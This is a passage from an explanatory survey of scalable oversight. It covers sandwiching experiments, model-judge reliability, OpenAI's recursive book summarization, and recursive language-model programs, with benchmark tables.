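| Model alone, best method tried | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Confidence-weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The two excluded participants had scored 84% and 89% without help, better than the model. Sandwiching requires participants who lack something the model can supply, but Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that the exclusion makes it harder to see cases where the model doesn't help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which would be impossible on a task nobody can check. Even when the group vote reached the highest possible confidence, it was right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY.

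Participants came up with something like decomposition on their own. On MMLU, they asked for definitions and single facts before asking about the whole question. They also turned each answer choice into a separate true-or-false question and reset the conversation between questions, much as H sends subquestions to separate copies of X.

It is doubtful that these tactics caused the gains. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that participants did worse on MMLU questions when they exchanged more than one turn with the model. Participants may have had longer conversations about harder questions. But the pattern also fits a simpler strategy, in which participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This strategy would outperform both the person and the model working alone without anyone judging the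 model's arguments, but it would stop improving on the model once the model knew everything the person did.

In their own experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of the constructed language Lojban. The participants knew little about these subjects, and the model's direct answer was right on exactly three of the four questions. The instructions recommended the tactics from the earlier study. Participants answered about 55% of the questions correctly at first and 71% after talking to the model, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting its direct answer. People who first read the model's arguments for both answers did better when the model was wrong, but showed no clear advantage overall. In a second study, people who researched a model's answers online became more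 confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also tried to use GPT-3.5 as a stand-in for each participant. They showed it one of the person's conversations, told it to imitate that person's way of questioning, and tested it on 72 new questions on which it normally scored 75%. None of the 192 imitations raised the score by ten points. The best reached 84.9%, which could be luck given the number of attempts.

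### How closely model judges match people

Studies from 2025 and 2026 differ on how well models can stand in for human judges, partly because people agree with each other more on some tasks than on others. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measures agreement with kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. On the PandaLM dataset, the best model judge reached 0.753 and people reached 0.920. On Judge's Verdict, another dataset, the model reached 0.620 and people only 0.562. So a model can look as good as a person on tasks where people often disagree, yet fall well short where they mostly agree.

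In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts relabelled a sample of model judges' decisions without seeing the original labels. The judges agreed with the experts about as much as the experts agreed with one another. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) reports that some models match human annotators at rating debate speeches, although strong models tend to give lower scores than people do.

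*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, reports less favourable results. Three recent models agreed with each other far more than three human annotators did, but even GPT-5.5's ranking, which was the closest to the human one, correlated with it at only 0.33. Researchers who checked the models only against each other would have overestimated how well they represent people.

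Model judges also respond to things that shouldn't matter. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that strong models agree with human preferences more than 80% of the time, but favour answers because of their position or length, or because the judge wrote them. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), every model tested as a legal judge was sensitive to the order of the parties and arguments. Human judges may have similar weaknesses, and the study calls for a comparison with senior lawyers and judges, since earlier work on persuasion mostly used paid survey respondents. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that model judges' standards shifted with the pair of answers they were comparing. Having the judge write down its criteria first and apply them to every pair greatly reduced this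 problem.

Human overseers also start with opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate and consultancy on 121 claims about COVID-19, a topic the researchers chose partly because they could find people with strong and differing beliefs about it. A single model prompted to be neutral would not reproduce that range of beliefs.

Adding model judges helps little if they make the same mistakes, as *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found for juries of models. By the standard formula for averaging correlated measurements, K judges whose errors have correlation ρ are about as reliable as K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent judges. With a correlation of 0.6, five judges are about as reliable as 1.5 independent ones. Shared mistakes also limit how far Möhn's encouraging result applies to model overseers. Distillation may smooth out a judge's occasional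 slips, but a preference for long answers would appear throughout the training data, and X would learn it.

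## Summarizing whole books with human feedback on the parts

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, to summarize novels averaging more than 100,000 words. They trained it on judgements that people made with its help, whereas people in the sandwiching experiments worked with a language model but did not retrain it. Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2018 paper, was one of the project's two managers.

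Paid labelers took more than twelve hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarize it. So that nobody had to read a whole book during training, Wu and colleagues had labelers write and compare summaries of short passages, then summaries of those summaries, and so on up to the full book.

### The tree of summaries

A fixed program divides each book into passages of about 600 tokens, a token being a short word or part of a longer one. The model summarizes each passage in at most 128 tokens. The program then joins ten to thirteen of these summaries, and the model summarizes the result. At later levels, the program joins up to eight summaries at a time for the model to summarize, until one summary covers the whole book. An average book had about 200 passages and about 20 summaries on the next level, and usually needed two more levels.

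Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books* gives the word counts for *Romeo and Juliet*, from OpenAI's online demonstration:

| Text | Words |
|---|---|
| The play | 25,433 |
| 72 summaries of passages | 5,809 |
| 7 summaries of those summaries | 692 |
| Final summary | 116 |

The model reads the book itself only at the lowest level. A passage from the middle of a novel may make little sense alone, so the program puts earlier summaries from the same level in front of it. To summarize pages 5 and 6, for example, the model receives those two pages and the last part of the summaries of pages 1 to 4. GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at once, so including the earlier pages themselves would have left too little room.

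The earlier summaries don't always help enough. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand for a dance, and the model reported a marriage proposal. An early summary may also drop a detail in a mystery novel that looks unimportant until the last chapter. A slow build-up of love or resentment can also be lost if each sign of it is too small for a chapter summary.

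### Training with demonstrations and comparisons

Labelers first wrote summaries of their own, and Wu and colleagues trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Labelers then compared pairs of summaries that the current model had written of the same text. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each summary a score, such that the difference between two scores predicts the log odds that a labeler prefers one to the other. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the summarizing model to get high scores. In the usual form of this method, the quantity to maximize is

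r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where x is the text, y is the summary and r is the reward model's score. The probabilities π and π₀ are those that the current model and the starting model give to the summary. The second term is a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point, where the reward model's scores are more trustworthy. In most runs β was 0.02.

The researchers repeated the comparisons and the reinforcement learning many times, but started each run from a model trained only by imitation. Continuing from the previous run's model made the summaries less varied, and at one point the model strongly favoured openings of the form "[X] reflects".

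At the lowest level, labelers read the passage itself, so this part of the training was ordinary human feedback. The model began to help one level up, where labelers read ten to thirteen of its short summaries instead of 6,000 to 8,000 tokens of the novel. They then wrote or compared summaries of those summaries.

Labelers had to judge each summary only against the text the model had been given, which above the lowest level meant other summaries. If a lower summary wrongly reported a marriage proposal, a good summary on the next level would repeat it. Labels above the lowest level therefore didn't record whether a summary was true to the book. Wu and colleagues would have preferred labelers to judge summaries against the book, using the lower summaries as an aid and consulting the original text when those were confusing. They chose the simpler version because of GPT-3's short input limit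 and the extra work for labelers and engineers. Training also rewarded each summary separately, so the model got no extra reward for keeping a detail that would matter several levels higher.

### Ratings by people who had read the books

Wu and colleagues ran their main test on the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the review site Goodreads. These books were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labelers read each book, wrote a summary, and rated the other labeler's summary and three summaries from each of several models on a scale from 1 to 7. The labelers agreed nearly 80% of the time about which of two model summaries was better.

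The best model, with 175 billion parameters, received a 6 for just over 5% of its 120 summaries (about six) and a 5 for just over 15%. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) describes a 6 as similar to the average rating of a human summary. On average, the model's summaries were rated far below the human ones.

Labelers complained most often that the model confused characters and attributed one character's actions to another. Many summaries listed disconnected events and missed the point of the story, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. All six nonfiction books ranked among the eleven with the highest-rated model summaries, ahead of most of the novels.

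Reinforcement learning produced significantly better book summaries than imitation alone at 175 billion parameters, but the difference was smaller at 6 billion. The reinforcement-trained models had also used much more human data, so Wu and colleagues ran a fairer test on opening passages with the smaller model. Training on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as imitating 10,000 demonstrations. With twice as much data of each kind, the mixture was significantly better. A comparison took a labeler about 1.8 minutes and a demonstration 6.5, so the advantage is larger when measured in hours of human work. This is probably the most useful result for a project that depends on people's time, although it concerns feedback on short texts and doesn't depend on decomposition.

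### BookSum and NarrativeQA

Wu and colleagues compared their models with earlier systems on the test set of BookSum, a collection of books with reference summaries. They used two metrics: ROUGE, which measures overlap in wording with the reference, and BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meaning.

| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, trained on BookSum | 39.46 | 13.77 | 0.060 |
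| GPT-3 175B, trained on the first subtree | 43.19 | 17.10 | 0.178 |
| GPT-3 175B, trained on the full tree | 41.51 | 16.88 | 0.182 |
| GPT-3 6B, trained on the full tree | 36.79 | 14.84 | 0.125 |
| Sentences picked with the reference in view | 46.62 | 18.31 | 0.082 |

The 175-billion-parameter models set a new record, but the researchers got these scores by joining the summaries from one level below the top, because the final summaries were much shorter than the reference summaries. GPT-3 may also have seen some of the books before. When the researchers changed many of the names in a Harry Potter book, including Voldemort's, the model still replaced "you-know-who" with "Voldemort".

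NarrativeQA is a benchmark of questions about whole books and film scripts. A separate question-answering model was given the summaries instead of the original text and reached a ROUGE-L score of about 21.6. The best earlier system, which was far smaller, scored 32.0, and OpenAI amended its first claim about this benchmark after learning of that result. Prior knowledge is a serious problem here too, since GPT-3 achieved the best score on every measure but one when it answered without any summary.

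In a small trial on NarrativeQA, the researchers inserted the question at every step of the decomposition tree and told the model to answer it or else summarize whatever was relevant. By their own count, the final text correctly answered 29 of 100 questions, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. The model could therefore find much of the information that its general summaries had left out, but it had to process the whole book again for each question.

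### What labels higher in the tree added

Wu and colleagues started by training the model to summarize only the first ten to thirteen passages of each book. They then added the first task of summarizing those summaries, which completed what they call the first subtree, and later trained on tasks from the whole tree.

The first subtree covers about 6% of an average book. Models trained on it alone still summarized whole books about as well as models trained on the full tree, and they scored slightly higher on NarrativeQA and ROUGE. They had learned to combine summaries from the opening of a book and could do the same at higher levels of the tree, where they had never trained.

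Further training on the full tree made the largest model worse. The researchers noticed the drop before the final test and used an earlier version for their other results. They suggest several possible causes, including too little tuning, too few passages among the training tasks, and a bug. Labels on the higher levels were also noisier, because labelers agreed less when the summaries they read were less coherent.

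Labels from the beginning of a book are enough, which saves human effort but weakens the experiment as a test of iterated amplification. Each round of iterated amplification should bring better labels on harder questions, but here the labels that people gave with the most help from the model produced no measurable gain. They were unnecessary because summarizing eight summaries is much like summarizing twelve. The similarity is much weaker in a task like designing a transit system, where one subtask might be estimating the number of passengers at one stop.

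Labeling parts still saves a lot of time. Tasks on the higher levels took a labeler 10 to 15 minutes, while reading and summarizing a whole book took more than 13 hours, so Wu and colleagues estimate that whole-book labels take over 50 times as long. In the time needed for 100,000 labels on parts, labelers could have summarized at most 2,000 books. The factor would be smaller if each reader supplied many labels. For example, twelve hours of reading spread over twenty comparisons adds 36 minutes to each. The researchers found it difficult to get several distinct summaries of a book from one person, but each reader in the final test rated many summaries written by the models.

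### Inputs that shift with every round

Above the lowest level, the model's inputs are its own earlier outputs, so training changes its inputs as well as its outputs. Suppose model A summarizes passages, labelers compare second-level summaries based on those passage summaries, and training on the comparisons produces model B. When B summarizes a book, it writes its own passage summaries, which may be shorter than A's or leave out different things. At the second level, B then works from a kind of text it did not see in training. New labels on B's summaries can correct this, but training on them produces a model C, which changes the inputs again.

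Wu and colleagues call this auto-induced distributional shift. They say it is worse higher in the tree and later in the book, where more of the input comes from the model. They did not measure it systematically, but they found that more training on passages led to better-rated summaries one level up. The benefit of better inputs apparently outweighed the harm of unfamiliar ones, at least for that step. The 2018 experiments updated H′ and X continuously, whereas Wu and colleagues used an older model to prepare the trees before reinforcement learning. They leave open whether generating the trees during training would work better.

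Repeated summarizing also loses information even if nobody retrains the summarizer. In *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (2019), chains of people who summarized one another's summaries of scientific studies kept fewer key phrases at every step than people in a control condition. The losses were greatest for the studies' outcomes and conclusions, while less important details often became more prominent. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that distortion built up similarly when language models repeatedly processed their own output, though tighter prompts and less random sampling reduced it. This may help explain why whole-book summaries by Wu and colleagues' models were rated lower than summaries at any single step.

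Ou and Lapata (2025) report in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* that merging summaries recursively can amplify a model's false statements. When they gave Llama 3.1 models relevant parts of the original document during merging, the summaries of legal and narrative texts improved consistently. They tested models rather than human labelers, but the result supports Wu and colleagues' view that judging summaries only against other summaries was a weakness.

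### How close the experiment came to iterated amplification

Wu and colleagues describe their method as a specific instance of iterated amplification with two differences. The decomposition is fixed, and training starts with the leaves, the passages at the bottom of the tree, instead of using the entire tree from the start. The fixed decomposition matters more. A program cut up the text by length, whereas in the 2018 experiments H chose each subquestion and could react to the last answer. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether people can decompose a task well.

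The experiment clearly meets two of the five conditions. The labels came from human judgement without an external check, and improved models wrote the summaries for later rounds. Copies of the model also helped produce the training targets, but only above the lowest level.

Distillation is mostly missing. The researchers trained the model on the labelers' judgements, but it learned only to combine a few summaries into one. It never learned to summarize a book in one call, so every new book still needs the whole tree. They point out that a single call would have required a model with a much longer input limit, and would have saved little because most of the computation goes into reading the passages.

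The task was also within the overseers' abilities, since they could read a whole book if paid for the time, as they did for the final test. It was hard mainly because of the amount of text, as with the contract of several thousand pages. The experiment does not show whether the same approach would help with a task that people could not judge even with unlimited time.

### Human labels on parts since 2021

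Much of the later work on rewarding the parts of a task has replaced human labelers with automatic labeling. *StepWiser* (2025) notes that earlier researchers paid people to mark each step of a mathematical solution as right or wrong, but most of that data belongs to companies that don't share it. Its method continues the solution many times from a given step and counts how often the final answer is correct, which requires an answer key. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that automatic step labels can still be less reliable than human ones.

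For longer tasks, models often do the labelling. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) used two language models to grade the steps of data analyses. A manual check of 100 labels found 86% correct. For long research tasks, *Thomson* (2026) rewards planning, retrieving documents and writing the report separately, and relies on a judge model to pick out the claims it checks.

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), human annotators highlighted the phrases they liked or disliked in a model's answers about articles, reviews and other documents. Wu and colleagues had also collected highlights of errors, but a first attempt to use them for the reward model did not help. The answers in the 2025 study were short enough for annotators to compare whole as well, so the highlights made feedback more precise but did not help annotators evaluate anything they couldn't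 already judge.

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) addresses tasks that are beyond any single expert. It divides the work by field of expertise instead of by subtask. An expert who doesn't know the right answer may still be able to rule out a wrong one. Suppose each question has K possible answers and experts rule out one of the K − 1 wrong answers at random. If they rule out the model's answer on a fraction q of the questions, its accuracy is 1 − (K − 1)q. With five possible answers and q = 5%, for example, the accuracy is 80%. People can thus measure a model's accuracy on questions they cannot answer, but only if the possible answers are known in advance, which they aren't for a book summary.

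*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) still presents the method as something researchers could try, with people checking easier subtasks and their judgements being carried up to the main task. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes the evidence for such methods as limited and says how people and highly capable models should divide the work is still an open question.

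## Language-model programs that call themselves on subproblems

Wu and colleagues' summarizer had to run its whole tree of calls for every new book. Many later systems also run a tree of calls for each new input, but without training the model. A program gives a language model a question, lets it send subquestions to new calls, and returns the answers to the call that sent the subquestions. Each new call starts with an empty context (the text a model has access to while it works), so its only information about the problem is what the subquestion contains.

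Language-model programs that call themselves on subproblems resemble HCH, an imagined tree in which a person answers questions by consulting copies of themselves. Each call handles one question, can make further calls, and returns only an answer, so no call has to process the whole problem. But no person takes part, so the model usually decides how to split a question and what counts as a good answer. The tree often has only one or two levels below the top, whereas HCH has no depth limit. The lower calls may also go to a smaller and cheaper model, while the person in HCH consults equally capable copies. Nobody trains the model on the results, so there is no distillation step and no second round of amplification.

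### Self-ask and the compositionality gap

Ofir Press and colleagues introduced an early version of the idea, self-ask, in 2022. They had noticed that GPT-3 models often answered two questions correctly but failed a question that combined them. For example, a model might correctly say who wrote a book and when that author was born, but give the wrong year when asked directly when the book's author was born. They defined the compositionality gap as the fraction of questions a model gets wrong among those whose subquestions it answers correctly. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach et al., 2023) gives the gap they measured as around 40%.

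Writing out a chain of reasoning before the answer narrowed the gap. Self-ask narrowed it further by having the model write and answer follow-up questions before answering the original question. The model does this in one continuous text rather than in a tree of separate calls, but it already both chooses the subquestions, which is the overseer's role, and answers them.

Newer models have the same weakness. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) tested Llama 3, OLMo 2, DeepSeek and GPT models on a wider range of two-step tasks, such as adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. Models still got each step right, x → f(x) and f(x) → g(f(x)), while getting the full task x → g(f(x)) wrong. In such cases, a few extra calls can produce an answer that the model can't give directly, as amplification requires. The gap between stepwise and direct accuracy also shows how much distillation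 would have to improve the model's direct answers.

### Debugging a decomposition by hand

Reppert and colleagues, including Andreas Stuhlmüller, worked at Ought, the organization that developed the research assistant Elicit. Stuhlmüller also helped write the 2019 list of projects on iterated amplification. Iterated decomposition repeatedly improves the program around the model and leaves the model itself mostly unchanged.

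The developers began with a two-step program that found the paragraph of a paper most relevant to a question and then answered the question from that paragraph. They ran it on papers for which they had correct answers. When it failed, they used a tool called ICE, which displays the inputs and outputs of every call, to find the step responsible. They then split that step into smaller ones or changed its instructions, and ran the program again.

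One task was to say whether a medical trial had used a placebo and, if so, what the placebo was. The starting program got the first part wrong for 14 trials, all of which had used a placebo. It had picked a poor paragraph as evidence each time, so the developers concentrated on helping it find better evidence.

| Method | Was there a placebo? (48 cases) | What was it? (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 71% | 25% |
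| Paper placed in one prompt | 69% | 30% |
| Final decomposition | 98% | 65% |
| Keyword search, no language model | 94% | 10% |

For the first part, the final program listed the groups in the trial and asked whether any looked like a placebo group, as the developers did when reading. It also asked what each paragraph implied about a placebo and combined the answers. The records in ICE showed that nearly all the improvement came from the paragraph-by-paragraph method, which fits Evans and colleagues' doubts about copying people's usual methods. The keyword search did nearly as well on this part, so the question may have been too easy to be a good test of decomposition. The keyword search did much worse at describing the placebo, because the relevant details were often scattered through the paper.

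Extra steps could also lower accuracy. In a second task, the program had to report how well participants in each group had kept to their treatment. Better selection of paragraphs raised accuracy from 53% to 61%, but adding a step to discard unnecessary paragraphs lowered it to 54%, as did adding a step to fill in missing context. Showing the model examples of expert answers brought accuracy to 70%. The same program then raised accuracy on 100 questions about language-processing papers from 38% to 69%, so the improvements were not specific to medicine.

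Reppert and colleagues wanted people to be able to inspect a model's reasoning instead of judging only its final answer, which a model might learn to make look better than it is. But they had the correct answers throughout and used them to decide which changes to keep. Developers working on a task whose answers nobody can check would have to recognize a bad step just by reading it. The researchers also listed distillation as future work, to reduce the compute that complex decompositions need.

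### A prompt held as a variable

In Ought's programs, people designed the decomposition and the model made only occasional choices. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, leave the choice to the model. Their system answers questions about very long texts as follows:

1. The system stores the user's prompt as a variable in a Python session. It tells the model how long the prompt is, how it begins and how to read parts of it.
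2. The model writes code and the session runs it. The code can search the prompt, cut it into pieces and send any piece to another model call.
3. The system adds the code and a short excerpt of anything it printed to the model's context. The full results stay in the session's variables.
4. The model writes more code until it sets a variable called `Final`, whose value the system returns as the answer.

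Suppose a file lists 3,000 questions and the user wants to know which type of question is most common. The model can print a few lines to see the format, then write a loop that sends 50 questions at a time to a fresh model call and asks for the type of each. After sixty calls, the program counts the labels in Python, so the top-level model never reads most of the file.

The loop lets a few lines of code start thousands of calls. In many earlier systems, a model had to write out each subtask in words before delegating it, so it could delegate only a few. The code can also join the results of the calls into an answer longer than the model could write in a single output.

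Like H in the 2018 experiments, Zhang and colleagues' top-level model can't see the context. But H split each puzzle by fixed rules, whereas the top-level model chooses how to divide each new prompt and can change its approach after seeing the results.

How the model first decomposes a task greatly affects how well it does. On a task that required labelling many entries, GPT-5 chose better first decompositions and did better overall when its instructions included examples of earlier runs, even from unrelated tasks. Qwen3-Coder, an open model with 480 billion parameters, needed an extra warning against making too many calls, because without it the model made thousands for basic tasks.

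### Scores at each depth of recursion

Zhang and colleagues varied how many levels of calls the system could use. At depth 0, the model can run code on the prompt but can't call another model. At depth 1, its code can make ordinary model calls. At depth 2, the called models get their own Python sessions and can make further calls, and depth 3 adds another level.

The experiments used four tests. CodeQA consists of multiple-choice questions about collections of computer code. Each BrowseComp-Plus question requires information from several documents out of 1,000. In OOLONG, the model has to label nearly every entry in a dataset and combine the labels. In OOLONG-Pairs, it has to consider nearly every pair of entries. The scores are percentages.

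| System | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5, depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| GPT-5, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder alone | 20.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 0 | 66.0 | 46.0 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
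| Qwen3-Coder, depth 1 | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 2 | 54.0 | 68.0 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 3 | 44.0 | 68.7 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

In the GPT-5 rows, GPT-5 worked only at the top level, and the smaller GPT-5-mini answered all the calls below it. The system therefore resembles a capable overseer with weaker assistants, rather than one consulting copies of itself. The gains show that assistants can be useful without being as good as the overseer.

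Much of the improvement over GPT-5 alone comes from searching the documents with code, not from recursion. The BrowseComp-Plus documents total 6 to 11 million tokens, but GPT-5 can take in only 272,000, so it scored zero on its own. Searching with code, without recursion, raised the score to 88%. OpenCode, a coding assistant, scored 94% when it could read the documents from a file, higher than the recursive system at any depth.

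OOLONG is a better test of decomposition because its 131,000 tokens fit into GPT-5's context. GPT-5 did worse with code alone than when it read the text directly. Code can search for words but can't classify questions by type, so without further calls the models had to rely on keywords. Letting GPT-5 pass this classification to GPT-5-mini raised its score from 36% to 56%.

The benefit of going deeper than one level is less certain. OOLONG has 50 tasks, so the rise from 56% to 58% is a single task. The CodeQA score peaked at depth 2 and then fell below its depth-1 score. Only OOLONG-Pairs scores improved substantially at every level, and that test has just 20 questions. Comparing every pair of entries takes far more work than labelling each entry once, which may be why a second and third level helped more there. The depth-3 system also cost less per question on this test than the version without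 any calls, averaging $0.39 compared with $0.69.

With deeper recursion, Qwen3-Coder scored higher on BrowseComp-Plus but much lower on OOLONG. Zhang and colleagues attribute its worse average at greater depths to syntax errors in its code. Only the top-level model writes code at depth 1, but at depth 2 each call below it also writes code, and a failure there returns a bad result to the top-level model.

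An independent reproduction, *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026), found no benefit from a second level of recursion. Wang ran the published system with two other open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, on OOLONG and on a simple retrieval test that requires finding a number hidden in a long text.

| System | Hidden number | OOLONG |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 alone | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, depth 1 | 85.0 | 42.1 |
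| DeepSeek v3.2, depth 2 | 70.0 | 33.7 |
| Kimi K2 alone | 100.0 | 86.6 |
| Kimi K2, depth 1 | 90.0 | 60.0 |
| Kimi K2, depth 2 | 90.0 | 55.0 |

DeepSeek took an average of 3.6 seconds to find the hidden number alone, 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2. In one depth-2 run, it listed the "magic numbers" of nuclear physics instead of using the text. Kimi K2 sometimes returned a line of Python in place of its answer.

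Wang ran each condition once, on 20 questions, so the fall from 85% to 70% is a difference of three questions. DeepSeek's apparent gain on OOLONG is also misleading, because the model on its own had often found the right answer but given it in a long explanation that the scoring program didn't accept. The clearest result is Kimi K2's loss of more than 26 points on OOLONG at depth 1. The texts had at most 65,536 tokens, which Kimi K2 could read directly, so decomposition added opportunities for error without giving the model anything it needed. Wang did not test OOLONG-Pairs, where GPT-5 had gained most from depth.

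In theory, depth should matter a great deal. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, study a model that can call itself on a subproblem and receives only the answer back. Let S(n) be the longest context that any one call may use on an input of length n, with S(n) ≥ n. If calls can nest to any depth, such a model can solve every problem that a computer can solve in time

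2^(O(S(n))).

With a fixed limit on recursion depth, a model that calls itself can solve only problems that need memory proportional to S(n). A model can solve those problems without recursion by summarizing its notes whenever its context fills up. The proof assumes that the model never makes a mistake, and the recursion may need exponentially many levels of calls. Deep recursion can therefore extend what a reliable model can do, but a model that makes mistakes may fail before it benefits.

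People can help by choosing how to break a problem down. Zhang and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 long problems made of connected smaller ones, and tested the recursive system with and without written hints about how to divide each long problem.

| Problems solved (%) | Mathematics | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 | 38.7 |
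| Recursive, no hints | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 | 50.6 |
| Recursive, with hints | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 65.6 |

The recursive system did much worse than the model alone in mathematics and computer science when it had to decide for itself how to split a problem, but better in every subject when it was given the hints. This supports giving an overseer control over how to split a problem, though here the overseer contributed instructions written in advance, and the problems had known answers.

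### Voting on every step

Another way to deal with unreliable calls is to make each subtask so small that several calls can attempt it and the answer can be chosen by vote. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) does this with a system called MAKER, in which each call handles a single step, the smallest possible subtask.

Making s separate calls creates s opportunities to fail, but the paper argues that a single long call has the same problem, because its chance of being entirely correct also falls exponentially with length. With small steps, the system can correct a mistake before the next step builds on it.

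A simple calculation shows how much voting can help. If each step has a 1% chance of error, the chance of completing a million steps without a mistake is 0.99^1,000,000, which is effectively zero. Now suppose that nine independent calls attempt each step and the system takes the majority answer. A majority of them is wrong with probability

Σᵢ₌₅⁹ C(9, i) × 0.01ⁱ × 0.99⁹⁻ⁱ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁸,

and the chance of completing all million steps correctly rises to about 98.8%. The number of calls has grown ninefold.

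The calculation fails if the calls tend to make the same mistake, as juries of model judges do. To reduce this problem, MAKER discards outputs whose structure suggests a higher risk of error, especially shared errors.

This method suits tasks whose steps people already know, because voting makes the execution of a decomposition more reliable but can't repair a decomposition that leaves out something important. The Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 discs, and a simple rule gives each move from the current position. The instructions for every call can include that rule, and votes are easy to count because each move has one right answer. Nobody has such a rule for designing a transit system. Two calls might propose different but equally reasonable bus routes, and a vote between them wouldn't reveal that the designer should have considered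 the railway first.

### Models trained to recurse

Developers can also train a model to make better use of recursive calls. Zhang and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, a small model that had struggled with the recursive system because it did not write code well enough. They recorded 2,250 runs of the much larger Qwen3-Coder on 750 tasks. They removed runs that scored zero or ended after a single turn, leaving 1,072, and corrected common formatting mistakes. They then trained Qwen3-8B to predict what the top-level model had written at each turn.

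This training improved the small model's scores by a median of 28.3% across the four main tests, although the training tasks were unrelated to those tests. The model also became more than three times as fast, because it made fewer mistakes in managing its calls. Zhang and colleagues trained only the top-level behaviour, since answering a subquestion is much like answering any other question.

The paper describes the larger model's runs as distilled into the smaller one, but this differs from distillation in iterated amplification. In the multiplication example, the training would teach the model to split 384 × 19 and add the partial products, not to give 7,296 directly. The trained model learns to decompose a problem but still has to make the calls every time, so it is closer to H′, the imitator of the overseer, than to X. The runs also came from a stronger model and were selected partly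 using the benchmark's answer key.

Yang, Srebro and Li trained models on a similar skill, using records of programs solving puzzles. In one experiment, a model with 3 billion parameters had to decide whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables could satisfy a list of conditions. Each call chose a value for one variable and passed the simplified problem to a new call. If the new call answered "No", its parent call tried the opposite value. Evans and colleagues had proposed training on such records in 2019, but as part of a repeated cycle of amplification and distillation.

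The model was right on 98% of easy problems, 95% of medium ones and 64% of hard ones. It had trained only on the easy and medium ones. The best scores among four larger models were 88.0%, 64.8% and 52.9%, but those models were only prompted, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of recursion from the benefit of training on the task. Guessing would score 50%, so the result on hard problems is modest.

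In a second experiment, which controlled for training, Yang and colleagues used a solver's records to train three small networks of the same size to decide whether a player could force a win in Go on a four-by-four board. The first network wrote the whole search in a single text, the second erased parts of its working as it went, and the third used recursive calls. On searches longer than those in training, the first reproduced the solver's full search 1.0% of the time, the second 5.6%, and the third 38.5%.

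On test positions from the same distribution as the training data, all three networks named the right winner more than 96% of the time. When the researchers counted only answers backed by a valid search, the score fell from 96.9% to 81.6% for the network that wrote everything in one text, and from 99.2% to 96.9% for the recursive network. A correct answer was therefore not enough to show that a network had carried out the intended search.

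In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), Yang, Li and colleagues examine why separate contexts help on longer problems. They trained two copies of a six-layer Transformer to work out nested expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. In this example, doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7. Both copies learned from the same worked solutions, but one had the entire solution so far in its context, while the other had only its current subproblem and the answers returned to it.

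With enough data, both were nearly perfect on expressions like those in training, whose solutions had at most 595 tokens.

| Length of solution, relative to the training limit | Separate contexts | Entire solution visible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 3 to 5 times | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

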